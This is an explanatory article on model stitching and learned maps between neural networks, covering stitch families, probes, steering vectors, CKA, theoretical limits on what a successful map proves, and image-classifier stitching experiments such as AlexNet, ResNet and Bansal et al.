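# Model stitching and learned maps between neural networks as tests of shared concepts

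## How two networks are joined by a learned map

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trainable layer. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer, and the numbers in the list are called activations. If the joined network still performs well, many researchers take this as evidence that the two networks had learned similar representations. Researchers have more recently used the same technique to transfer single concepts, such as "this text is in French", from one language model to another. In both uses, it is less clear than it seems how much a success proves.

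### Why the raw numbers do not match

Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights usually end up about equally accurate, but the fortieth activation in one has no particular relation to the fortieth activation in the other. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, shows this with five training runs of the same autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on images of handwritten digits. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The clusters of digits fell into nearly identical arrangements when he found these directions separately for each run, but not when he applied the directions from one run to the others. He interprets this to mean that the five runs share a structure and differ in the coordinates that describe it.

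Part of the reason is algebraic, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Suppose a layer produces activations X and the next layer multiplies them by weights W. Replace X with XQ, where Q is any invertible matrix, and replace W with Q⁻¹W. The product is still XW, so the network behaves the same whichever Q is chosen.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, have a similar freedom. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Layers read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole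 stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behavior. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that single coordinates have special significance in real transformers. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each dimension. This still gives no reason to expect coordinate 40 to mean the same thing in two models.

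Plugging one network directly into another, without a map, fails. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues joined pairs of image classifiers this way and compared the output with that of the second network on its own. They used cross-entropy, which rises as the predicted probabilities get worse. On a task with ten classes, it averaged 6.99 for a small ten-layer network and 4.69 for the larger ResNet-20. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score about 2.3, so the joined networks did worse than an even guess. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak note that plugging in fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, although we wouldn't say that such networks had learned different things.

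### The stitched network

The remedy, which Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, is to learn the translation. Call the network that supplies the representation the *sender*, A, and the network that takes it in the *receiver*, B. The small layer between them is the *stitch*, s. The joined network is then

(later layers of B) ∘ s ∘ (early layers of A)

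where ∘ means "applied after", so the formula runs from right to left: the input passes through the early layers of A, then through s, then through the later layers of B. Both networks stay frozen, and training adjusts only the numbers inside s. The later layers of A and the early layers of B play no part when the joined network runs. (Papers differ in their lettering. For Bansal and colleagues, A is the receiver.)

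Freezing matters because a receiver whose later layers are trained along with the join can reach good accuracy whatever the sender provides. Bansal and colleagues tried this kind of training and found that it can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. A stitch with enough capacity would cause the same problem, since it could compute whatever the sender lacks. Researchers therefore restrict s to simple families of map, three of which are common.

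An *orthogonal map* rotates or reflects the whole space, so it preserves all distances and angles between representations. It fits well only if the two networks arrange their inputs in the same shape, and its standard form requires both networks' representations to have the same number of dimensions.

An *affine map* has the form s(a) = Ma + c, where a is the sender's representation, M is any matrix and c is a constant offset. The map can stretch, shear or flatten the space and join representations of different lengths. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) describes it as the consensus choice.

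Image networks keep one vector for each position on a grid laid over the picture. In these networks, an affine stitch takes the form of a *1×1 convolution*, which applies the same affine map at every position. It can mix the entries within a vector but cannot move information between positions, so it could not repair a sender whose grid positions had been shuffled.

The usual stitch for transformers also applies the same affine map to every token. There are two common ways to train the stitch, whatever the architecture.

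*Task-loss matching* runs inputs through the whole joined network, compares the outputs with the correct labels (or with B's own outputs), and adjusts s to reduce the error. This objective doesn't require s(a) to resemble anything B's early layers would produce.

*Direct matching* chooses s so that s(a) is as close as possible to b, the receiver's own representation of the same input, usually by minimising the average squared distance between them. It doesn't use the final answers and needs no labels. For linear and orthogonal maps, a formula gives the best s directly.

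The two objectives can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of layers. For both, the usual score compares the joined network's performance with that of the receiver alone. Bansal and colleagues call the difference in error the stitching penalty. A penalty of 3% on an image task means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's lowers accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

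### A small example

Suppose that both networks represent an input with just two numbers, and that three inputs give these vectors:

| Input | Sender, a | Receiver, b | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | fitting |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | fitting |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | checking |

The two columns have little in common when compared number by number. A linear map (an affine map without the offset) that fits the first two inputs must send (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The only such map is s(a₁, a₂) = (−a₂, 2a₁). It also fits the third input, since s(1, 1) = (−1, 2), which is the receiver's vector.

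Only input 3 tests the map. A linear map in two dimensions has four free numbers, and inputs 1 and 2 supply four equations, so the map would have fitted them perfectly whatever vectors the receiver had produced for them. If the receiver had produced (5, 5) for input 3, the fit would have looked just as good, but the check would have failed. An affine map also has an offset, which brings it to six free numbers. If it were fitted on all three inputs, it would match any three receiver vectors, leaving no input to check it on. Lenc and Vedaldi had the same problem on a larger scale when they learned maps that predict how a standard set of image features changes as a picture is turned or resized. A plain least-squares map had about a million entries and overfitted badly with 1,000 training images.

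The example also shows how the choice of map family affects the result. The map s is a quarter turn followed by a doubling of the vertical axis. The best orthogonal map for inputs 1 and 2 is the quarter turn alone, which sends the third input to (−1, 1), one unit from the correct point. Whether these two networks match therefore depends on whether uneven stretching counts as a difference, and the data don't determine this. Kornblith and colleagues think it should count, because networks from different random starts tend to agree on which directions vary most, and a measure that ignores stretching discards this agreement.

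### Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and CKA

Here, a concept is a property of the input that a person could name and label. Three tools connect concepts to representations, and a fourth compares whole sets of representations without using concepts.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a representation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a probe for "cat". Researchers collect the activations for pictures with and without cats, then train a classifier, typically a linear one, to separate them. A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold. If a probe classifies well, researchers usually conclude that the model has learned information relevant to the property (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021).

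A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's residual stream while the model runs, to change its behaviour without changing its weights. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains one by subtracting the activations for one prompt (such as "hate") from those for its opposite ("love"). *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common variant, which takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. Scaling the vector up or down strengthens or weakens its effect.

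A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not need a list of concepts in advance. Models seem to encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so single coordinates tend to mix several concepts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives this as the reason for using SAEs. The SAE's encoder turns a representation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus an offset, to rebuild the original vector. People then work out what each feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

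*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a stitch can transfer steering vectors, probes and SAEs between related language models. In the small example, the map turns the sender's steering vector (1, 0) into the receiver's (0, 2). Any offset in the map cancels because a direction is a difference between two representations, so Chen and colleagues map directions with the matrix alone. The same map lets a probe built for the receiver be used on the sender. If the receiver's probe tests whether the second coordinate exceeds 1, the equivalent probe on the sender tests whether 2a₁ exceeds 1, which means the first coordinate exceeds one half. An SAE needs maps in both directions, one to bring the new model's activations to the old SAE and one to take the SAE's output back.

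*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) needs no learned map. It takes a set of inputs, works out how similar each pair of them is inside one network, does the same inside the other, and scores how well the two patterns of similarity agree, from 0 to 1. In the linear version, with the activations of the two networks in matrices X and Y (one row per input, each column shifted to average zero), the formula is

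CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating a representation or scaling it evenly leaves the score alone, and uneven stretching changes it. For the three inputs above CKA comes to about 0.91. Without the doubling of the vertical axis it would be 1.

### Three standards for "the same concept"

When a probe or steering vector still works after being transferred from one model to another, people may mean quite different things by saying that the models share the concept. It helps to distinguish three standards for this claim.

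The least demanding standard is *same information*, which requires that the concept can be read from both representations. A probe that works on both networks is enough to meet it, but doesn't show whether either network uses what the probe finds.

*Same use* also requires the later layers of both networks to act on the information in the same way. For a single network, the philosopher Harding has proposed that the system must use the information to perform its task, a requirement that *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports as the Use Criterion. A driving network might encode the colour of every parked car in its activations while its later layers ignore colour. A probe would find the colour, but changing it would not alter the steering. For two networks, the test is whether the same change to the concept shifts both outputs in the same way. *Representation in large language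 models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. The objection also applies to stitching to some extent, since a stitching score always depends on the task that the joined network performs.

*Same response* requires both representations to respond to the same patterns in the input, including in inputs unlike those used to fit the map. Lenc and Vedaldi's definition of equivalent representations includes a similar requirement, that one map connect the two for every input, though an experiment can check only a sample. Suppose two language models each have a direction for "written in French", but one direction follows the vocabulary and the other follows the accented letters. The two directions agree on ordinary French prose, so a map fitted there will align them well. They disagree when the accents are removed, because the first direction has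 an *invariance* that the second lacks, meaning that its value doesn't change when the accents are removed.

These three don't build on one another. Two networks could respond to the same patterns while only one of them uses the result, and they could use a signal in the same way even though they detect it from different clues.

The distinction matters in AI safety, where researchers use probes and steering vectors to monitor models and change their behaviour. Rebuilding these tools for each new model takes a lot of computation, especially for SAEs, so Chen and colleagues propose training the most demanding parts on a small model and transferring them to a larger one. But a transferred probe for, say, requests for help with a weapon might meet only the standard of same information, and only on familiar text. It could then pass its tests but miss the unusual phrasings that most need monitoring.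 A transferred steering vector might change something that the larger model's later layers do not use. The same concern applies when one model is trained for longer. Bansal and colleagues took an image network's representations after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the training data, stitched each into the version from pass 80, and found them compatible, meaning that the joined network still labelled pictures well. That leaves open whether a probe built at pass 80 would pick out the same concept at pass 160.

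## What a successful map proves in principle

A successful stitch shows that at least one map in the chosen family makes the joined network work on the tested inputs. How much this means depends on how many maps the family contains and how hard the inputs are to satisfy. A failed stitch shows only that the search found no such map. One may still exist, because training through the receiver's later layers can settle on a poor solution, or because a good map lies just outside the family. (Direct matching with a linear map is an exception. The formula gives the best map for the fitting inputs, so a poor fit does rule out a close linear match on them.)

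To conclude that two networks share a concept, one also needs a reason to think the map would have failed if their concepts had differed, and for classifiers this reason is often missing.

### Three clusters and six perfect fits

Suppose that two networks sort pictures into cats, dogs and trucks, and that each represents a picture with two numbers. Averaging over the pictures in each class gives these points:

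| Class | Sender's mean | Receiver's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Dogs | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Trucks | (0, 1) | (−3, −3) |

The affine map s(a₁, a₂) = (3 − 3a₁ − 6a₂, 3a₁ − 3a₂) sends each of the sender's means to the receiver's mean for the same class. The map s(a₁, a₂) = (−3 + 6a₁ + 3a₂, −3 + 3a₁ + 6a₂) fits just as exactly, but it sends cats to trucks, dogs to cats and trucks to dogs. As the previous section noted, an affine map of the plane can match any three target points as long as the sender's means do not lie on one line, so all six ways of pairing the sender's classes with the receiver's fit perfectly. The fit of the correct pairing is therefore no evidence that the networks share a concept of cats.

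The same holds for K classes if the sender's representation has at least K − 1 dimensions and none of its class means lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. Ten classes need only nine dimensions, and an affine map can then produce any of their 3,628,800 pairings. Layers with hundreds or thousands of dimensions have far more than this requires.

A cat picture usually differs from the sender's cat mean by some vector d, and the stitch places it at the receiver's cat mean plus Md, where M is the map's matrix. When the clusters are tight compared with the distances between them, Md is small, and the receiver's later layers still classify the picture as a cat. This works whatever the clusters represent. The sender might have formed its cat cluster from the shape of the ears, or from the sofas that cats tend to sit on. Testing the stitch on new cat pictures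 won't distinguish these cases if the pictures also contain sofas. A later section covers direct tests of this with networks trained on noise and shifted labels.

Orthogonal maps are stricter because they preserve the distances between the class means, but they don't always rule out wrong pairings. If both networks place their three class means at the corners of equilateral triangles of the same size, a rotation or reflection (with an offset) can produce any of the six pairings.

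### Which relations a linear map has to preserve

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for a linear map to exist between two sets of concept vectors. Whenever a weighted sum of the sender's vectors is zero, the same weighted sum of the receiver's vectors must also be zero. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the sender, it must do so in the receiver. For an affine map, the condition only has to hold for sums whose weights add up to zero. Three concept vectors that don't lie on one line have no such relation, so an affine map can send them to any three targets.

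The condition becomes demanding once the concepts do stand in relations to one another. A familiar relation is the analogy: king is to queen as man is to woman, which in vectors means that king − queen = man − woman. One might expect two models that share enough analogies to be linked by a linear map. Gideoni and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, using four concepts that the sender represents with one number and the receiver with two:

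| Concept | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

The analogy holds in both models, since A − B equals C − D in each. But D is four times A in the sender and not in the receiver, so no linear map exists. Adding an offset would not help either. The sender's numbers are evenly spaced, while the receiver's second coordinate carries information the sender lacks, staying at 1 and then jumping to 2.

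Gideoni and colleagues prove that if the dot product of every pair of concept vectors is the same in both models, a linear map connects the models and preserves distances. Equal dot products are not necessary for a linear map, since one linked the two networks in the previous section's small example even though their dot products differed.

Gideoni and colleagues then tested whether image models and text models share analogies, using 15,455 analogies over 746 concepts. The text models ranked the concept that correctly completed the analogy among their top ten answers more than 75% of the time, and the image models less than 45%. The researchers conclude that no linear map can match concepts between the two kinds of model. This is right for an exact map, but analogies hold only approximately even in text models, and the theorem doesn't establish how good an approximate map could be.

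### Direction and map family

In the example with four concepts, a map does exist in the opposite direction, because dropping the second coordinate turns the receiver's vectors into the sender's. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain why stitching is asymmetric in general. They assume that the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of their input and that the stitch can be any function. A sender can then replace the receiver's early layers without loss if and only if its representation contains all the information about the labels that the receiver's does. The sender's representation may also contain more, so a single success establishes only a one-way relation.

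Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other, most clearly across a single layer of one network. Stitching from the layer's input to its output always works, because the layer itself can serve as the stitch. Stitching from the output back to the input may be impossible, because many layers discard information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore recommend training a stitch in each direction. They divide each joined network's accuracy by that of its receiver and use the lower ratio as the score.

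Stitching that works in both directions is still evidence only about the information the task needs. In the example with cats, dogs and trucks, stitches work in both directions for the wrong pairings as well as the right one. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations with the same information about a detailed set of labels also have the same information about any coarser set derived from it. The converse can fail, so two networks that can replace each other at telling animals from vehicles may differ in their information about which animal a picture shows.

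The choice of map family matters for a simpler reason. Every orthogonal map is also an orthogonal map with scaling (by a factor of one), and all of these are affine maps. The best map in a larger family fits at least as well as the best map in a smaller one, so measured similarity can only rise or stay the same as the family grows. Almudévar and Ortega measure it as

similarity = 1 − (smallest average squared error) / (variance of the receiver's representation)

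and again take the lower of the two directions. For the three inputs in the previous section's small example, going from sender to receiver and allowing an offset throughout, this comes to about 0.82 for orthogonal maps, 0.93 with scaling and 1 for affine maps. The last figure is automatic with only three points. A higher score under a larger family may thus reflect a real correspondence that the smaller family couldn't express, or just the extra freedom.

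Almudévar and Ortega checked these results on 58 image models, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. In every pair, similarity rose from orthogonal to scaled to affine maps. The accuracy ratio was often nearly the same in both stitching directions, but in many pairs it differed widely. When similarity approached 1, the joined network almost always kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy, but many joined networks also kept that much when similarity was low. All the models were supervised image classifiers, none was a transformer, and the researchers stitched only networks of the same general type, so language models could behave differently.

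### From close representations to good answers

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, put a limit on how badly a joined network can do when a linear map brings the two representations close together. One can write their bound as

E_joined ≤ (√E_B + κ√D)²

E_joined is the mean squared error of the joined network with the best linear stitch, and E_B is that of the receiver alone. D is the average squared distance between s(a) and the receiver's own b after the best direct matching. Moving the input to the receiver's later layers by some distance moves their output by at most κ times that distance. The later layers therefore magnify the stitch's error by at most κ, and in the worst case the result adds to the receiver's existing error.

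D provides the link to kernel alignment, which is CKA without first shifting the activations to average zero. Insulla and colleagues show that D equals the total spread of the receiver's representation minus a term for its overlap with the sender's, and this overlap is a form of kernel alignment. Greater overlap therefore makes D smaller and the bound tighter.

The bound is much more useful when κ is small. If E_B is 0.04 and D is 0.01, the joined network's error is at most 0.09 when κ is 1. When κ is 10, the bound rises to 1.44, which is 36 times the receiver's own error and guarantees very little.

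The bound also works only one way. Good alignment implies good stitching, but Insulla and colleagues point out that the converse need not hold. D counts every mismatch, including those in directions that don't affect the receiver's later layers, so a stitch trained by task-loss matching can produce the right answers even when its output is far from b.

Evidence from image networks suggests that this happens. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitches between small image networks could reach high accuracy when they joined a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspect that these stitches produce a representation that differs from the receiver's usual one but gives similar results. The cluster argument may explain why. If the late layer already separates the classes well, the stitch only has to put each cluster somewhere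 that leads to the right label.

Insulla and colleagues consider the extreme case of a stitch placed just before the output, where each network has only one linear layer left. The stitch's matrix and the receiver's last layer multiply into a single matrix, which training can make the best linear readout for the sender. The joined network's error then equals the sender's. The stitch's score therefore measures how good the sender is and gives no information about whether the receiver represents anything in the same way.

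### Maps without restriction

A larger family of maps can only improve the fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when the family is unrestricted in a related method called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers learn an invertible map from the network's activations to a set of new variables, some of which represent a step in the algorithm. They replace the values of those variables with values from a different input, map everything back, and let the network continue. The test succeeds if the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

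Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map may be any invertible function, such a map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the order and size of the network's layers.
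- The network solves the task.

Their experiments suggest that flexible maps can succeed even without the last assumption. They used Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps. Yet with an eight-layer nonlinear map, the test gave near-perfect results at every stage of training, including before training began. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

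The theorem is about algorithms, but similar reasoning applies to stitches. Suppose the sender gives every input its own representation. An unrestricted stitch could map each representation to the exact vector the receiver would have produced for the same input. The joined network would then match the receiver on every input, even if the sender had never been trained. The success of an unrestricted stitch therefore shows only that the sender keeps its inputs distinct.

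Real nonlinear stitches have a limited size, so they don't succeed automatically. It is hard to say how large a stitch can be before its success stops being informative, and Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Insulla and colleagues mention a useful check, stitching from a random, untrained sender to see how much of the performance comes from the stitch itself. All stitches need this check, especially nonlinear ones.

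The experiments also show why a failed map proves little. For one algorithm on a yes-or-no task, even the nonlinear maps stayed at about 50% accuracy. Further tests suggested that the network contained the necessary information but that the maps were too small to extract it.

### Four million numbers and 128 texts

Even a linear map has a great deal of freedom when the representations have many dimensions and there are few examples to fit. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with between one and two billion parameters: four transformers from different developers, and Mamba, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. They gave each model the same 160 short texts, averaged its final-layer activations over the tokens of each text, and fitted a linear map for each of the 20 ordered pairs of models. They fitted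 each map on 128 texts and tested it on the other 32, rotating the split so that every text was tested once. They then repeated the study with a second set of texts.

The largest of these maps has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million unknowns. The 128 texts supply 128 × 2,048 equations, or about 262,000, so there are 16 unknowns for every equation. As long as the sender's 128 vectors are linearly independent, as they normally are in 2,048 dimensions, a map of this size can reproduce the receiver's vectors exactly. It could do so even if the receiver's vectors were shuffled so that every text was paired with the wrong one, so how well the map fits these texts is not evidence of shared concepts.

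The other 32 texts make the test informative. For each one, Gabriel and colleagues mapped the sender's vector and checked whether the closest of the receiver's 32 vectors belonged to the same text. Random guessing would be right 3.1% of the time. The 20 maps were right between 70% and 97% of the time, with an average of 82% on one set of texts and 85% on the other. A map fitted to shuffled pairs should do no better than chance. Matching broad types of text can't alone explain the result either. The texts fell into eight categories, such as questions and factual statements, so a map that conveyed only the category would have to guess among about four texts and would be right about a quarter of the time.

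Many linear maps fit the 128 texts, and standard least-squares methods choose the smallest. This map treats a new text as a weighted mixture of those texts, plus a remainder that it ignores. It succeeds when roughly the same mixture describes the new text in the receiver. Success is evidence of shared structure, but retrieval is a lenient test because the mapped vector only has to be closer to the right text than to 31 others. The fitting texts don't determine what the map does in directions they don't cover, which matters when researchers use it to carry a single concept.

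Testing on new texts can also change which family of maps scores best. Gabriel and colleagues built a second kind of map by reducing each model's activations to the 100 directions of greatest variation and rotating all five models towards their common average. At the final layer, these rotations scored 0.91 and 0.93 on the two sets of texts, higher than the far more flexible linear maps. This is consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's result, which concerns the best possible fit. With so few texts, a map chosen from a larger family can fit well but generalise worse. In the middle layers, the linear maps scored higher, at 0.56 to 0.67 against 0.26 to 0.40 for the rotations, presumably because a rotation was too rigid to capture what the models had in common there.

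How much a held-out test proves depends on how much its inputs differ from the fitting data. The rotations, fitted on prose, still scored 0.90 on commands and lists, but only 0.30 on mathematical expressions, where chance was 0.10. These tests used just ten texts of each type, all written by the researchers. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map stopped working when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the fitting data.

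For networks that form tight clusters, the most revealing test is to leave a whole class out of the map's training data, because new pictures of a familiar class fall in a cluster the map has already learned to place. Gideoni and colleagues trained a small adapter between a frozen image model and a frozen language model so that the joined system could write captions. They removed from the paired training data several concepts that each model could already recognise separately. The joined system detected these concepts in only 1.2% of test cases, compared with 84% when the training data included them. Learning to map the concepts it was shown gave the adapter almost no ability to map new ones.

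## Stitching experiments between trained vision networks

Researchers first tried stitching on image classifiers, where the joined network is easy to score by its accuracy. The studies published between 2014 and 2023 used networks that are small by current standards and were mostly trained on the same dataset. A study from March 2026 repeated the test on large vision models that differ in both training data and training method. Most of these stitches work at some layers, if not all, so the main difficulty is knowing how different two networks must be for a stitch to fail.

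### Swapping the layers of AlexNet

In the original experiments, Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The three senders had similar designs but different training data. One was also trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs), and one on a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi trained a linear stitch on ImageNet pictures by task-loss matching, then measured how often the joined network's top prediction was wrong on held-out pictures. AlexNet alone is wrong 43% of the time.

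| Layers taken from the sender | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first two layers are nearly interchangeable, whatever data the sender was trained on. By the fifth layer, using the Places sender raises AlexNet's error by 22 percentage points. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that early layers encode images in a generic way and later layers specialise in their task. Even the worst result is far better than random guessing, which would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the Places network must carry a good deal of information about objects it was not trained to label.

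Accuracy also drops by 7 points at the fifth layer with the ImageNet sender, although it had learned the same task as the receiver. Some of this loss may come from training the stitch. In a longer version of the study, published in 2018, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched the layers of one network to themselves. A perfect stitch would have left the representation unchanged, but stitches trained from random starting values still lost a little accuracy. A loss of a few points is therefore weak evidence that two networks differ.

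In the 2018 version, Lenc and Vedaldi also joined networks of different designs. VGG16 is deeper than AlexNet and has an error of only 28.5%. AlexNet's error fell from 42.5% to 34.9% when its later layers received the output of VGG16's last convolutional block. Feeding AlexNet's representations into VGG16 nearly always raised VGG16's error. Stitching VGG16 into ResNet-50, a still more accurate network, failed, with errors above 90% wherever they placed the stitch. Lenc and Vedaldi suspect that this is because VGG16 lacks residual connections, the shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. VGG16 recognises ImageNet categories well on its own, so it has the information needed, and the failure must come from the form of that information or from the search for a map. They also found that two layers were more likely to be compatible when their grids had similar resolutions, and that resolution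 predicted compatibility better than depth did.

### Random starts, training methods and labels

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test a much broader claim, that good networks all learn similar representations. The alternative was that each network reaches high accuracy with its own representations, which are incompatible with those of other networks. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The stitch was a 1×1 convolution with a normalisation step on either side, which made it easier to train without widening the range of maps it could express.

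Researchers trained two copies of each of six network designs, including a 164-layer ResNet and a transformer, from different random starts. They then stitched one copy into the other at a range of depths. The stitching penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. Copies trained on separate sets of pictures gave similar results.

Bansal and colleagues next compared supervised training with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures and only a final linear classifier is trained on labels. They took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) and stitched each into a supervised ResNet-50. The penalty was at most 5 points. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, they stitched SimCLR and supervised networks together in both directions, with a penalty of at most 3 points. CKA between the same two networks ranged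 from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. They think the low scores reflect differences that don't matter for classification.

A sender trained on 25,000 pictures improved a receiver trained on 10,000, and a wide sender improved a narrow receiver, though a narrow sender did not improve a wide one. Longer training also produced representations that worked better in a less trained receiver. The amount of data made little difference in the first few layers and a large difference in the middle ones, which suggested that some layers need few examples. To check this, the researchers trained several early and late layers on only 5,000 pictures, froze them, and trained the rest of the network on the full set. The resulting network came within 2 or 3 points of one trained normally.

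They also varied the labels used to train the senders. One sender learned only to tell animals from objects, and others learned from labels of which 10%, 50% or 100% were random. The first half of each sender's layers worked about as well in a standard network as the standard network's own first half, except when the sender's labels were all random.

### What the controls rule out

These results would mean little if the stitch could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues argue that their stitch, a 1×1 convolution, is too simple to do so. It can be merged into a neighbouring layer, so the joined network has the same design as the originals. All but one of its layers come unchanged from the sender or the receiver.

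The first of two controls widened the stitch so that it could combine neighbouring positions, in steps from 1×1 up to 9×9. This had little effect on the error, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact size of the stitch. But the 1×1 stitch already did nearly as well as the receiver alone, so a wider stitch had little room to improve.

Second, they replaced the trained sender with an untrained one. The penalty was high at late layers, so the stitch can't classify pictures on its own. But the untrained sender worked well at the first few layers. Bansal and colleagues take this to mean that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones, and CKA shows the same trend. Hernandez and colleagues, who saw a similar effect in their controls, suggest that a stitch can easily undo a few random layers. Under either explanation, a low penalty at these layers isn't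 evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

The control is more useful at late layers. An untrained network doesn't cluster pictures of the same class, so the stitch has no clusters to map. The control therefore shows that the sender must supply information about the classes, but it doesn't show that the sender and receiver recognise the classes from the same features, which the claim requires.

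Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching has an advantage over CKA because a stitch can ignore irrelevant parts of a representation. If someone added 1,000 random numbers to a representation, CKA would fall, but a stitch could discard them and lose nothing. That is desirable when the extra numbers are noise, but a stitch would just as readily discard a concept that the sender has and the receiver lacks, provided the labels can be predicted without it. Their experiments therefore support the claim that good networks learn similar representations only in the sense that one network's representation can be used in place of another's for the task tested.

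### Starting the stitch from a good guess

Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached similar results in 2021 and looked more closely at how to train the stitch. They joined pairs of networks with the same design but different random initial weights, using a small ten-layer network and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. They first calculated the best linear map by direct matching, then used it as the starting point for task-loss matching. They compared 50 stitches that started from this map with 50 that started from random values. Starting from the direct match worked consistently well, while most of the random starts reached similar accuracy but some got stuck at poor solutions.

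With this method, the joined ResNet-20 networks were nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers. The worst result across the experiments came from stitching after the first convolutional layer of ResNet-20, where the joined network kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Wider networks did better. The stitches didn't need to match neurons one to one, and with task-loss matching, a stitch could still join the two networks usefully when 80–90% of its entries were set to zero.

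Early layers transferred across datasets more easily than late ones on faces, as in the Places experiment, but the raw percentages make this hard to see. The Inception networks predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face. When the sender was trained on ImageNet instead of faces, the joined network kept 97.0% of the receiver's accuracy at the latest layer tested. But most attributes have one answer that is much more common than the other, and always giving the common answer would achieve 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy. Measured from that baseline, the joined network kept only about three quarters of the receiver's advantage at the latest layer, compared with about 98% at the earliest layer tested.

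In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself, starting from a stitch that changed nothing, and then trained the stitch to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, ordinary stitches between separately trained ResNets gave an average CKA of 0.92. The receiver's later layers can evidently work with many inputs that are arranged quite differently from their usual ones.

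### Late layers in early positions

Bansal and colleagues had stitched only between corresponding depths. In a study published in 2023, Hernandez and colleagues tried every combination of depths. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each with 10 to 18 layers and an accuracy above 90%. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of the sender into every block of the receiver, resizing the grid where necessary.

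They expected each layer of the sender to match one or two layers of the receiver at about the same depth. Instead, as the section on the mathematics mentioned, late layers also stitched well into much earlier positions. If the sender has I blocks and the receiver has J, accuracy was high whenever

j / J ≤ i / I

where i is the sender's block and j is the receiver's. The output of a block two thirds of the way through the sender could therefore enter the receiver almost anywhere in its first two thirds. Stitches between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34 showed the same pattern in both directions. Untrained networks did not, apart from a few combinations at the very start or end.

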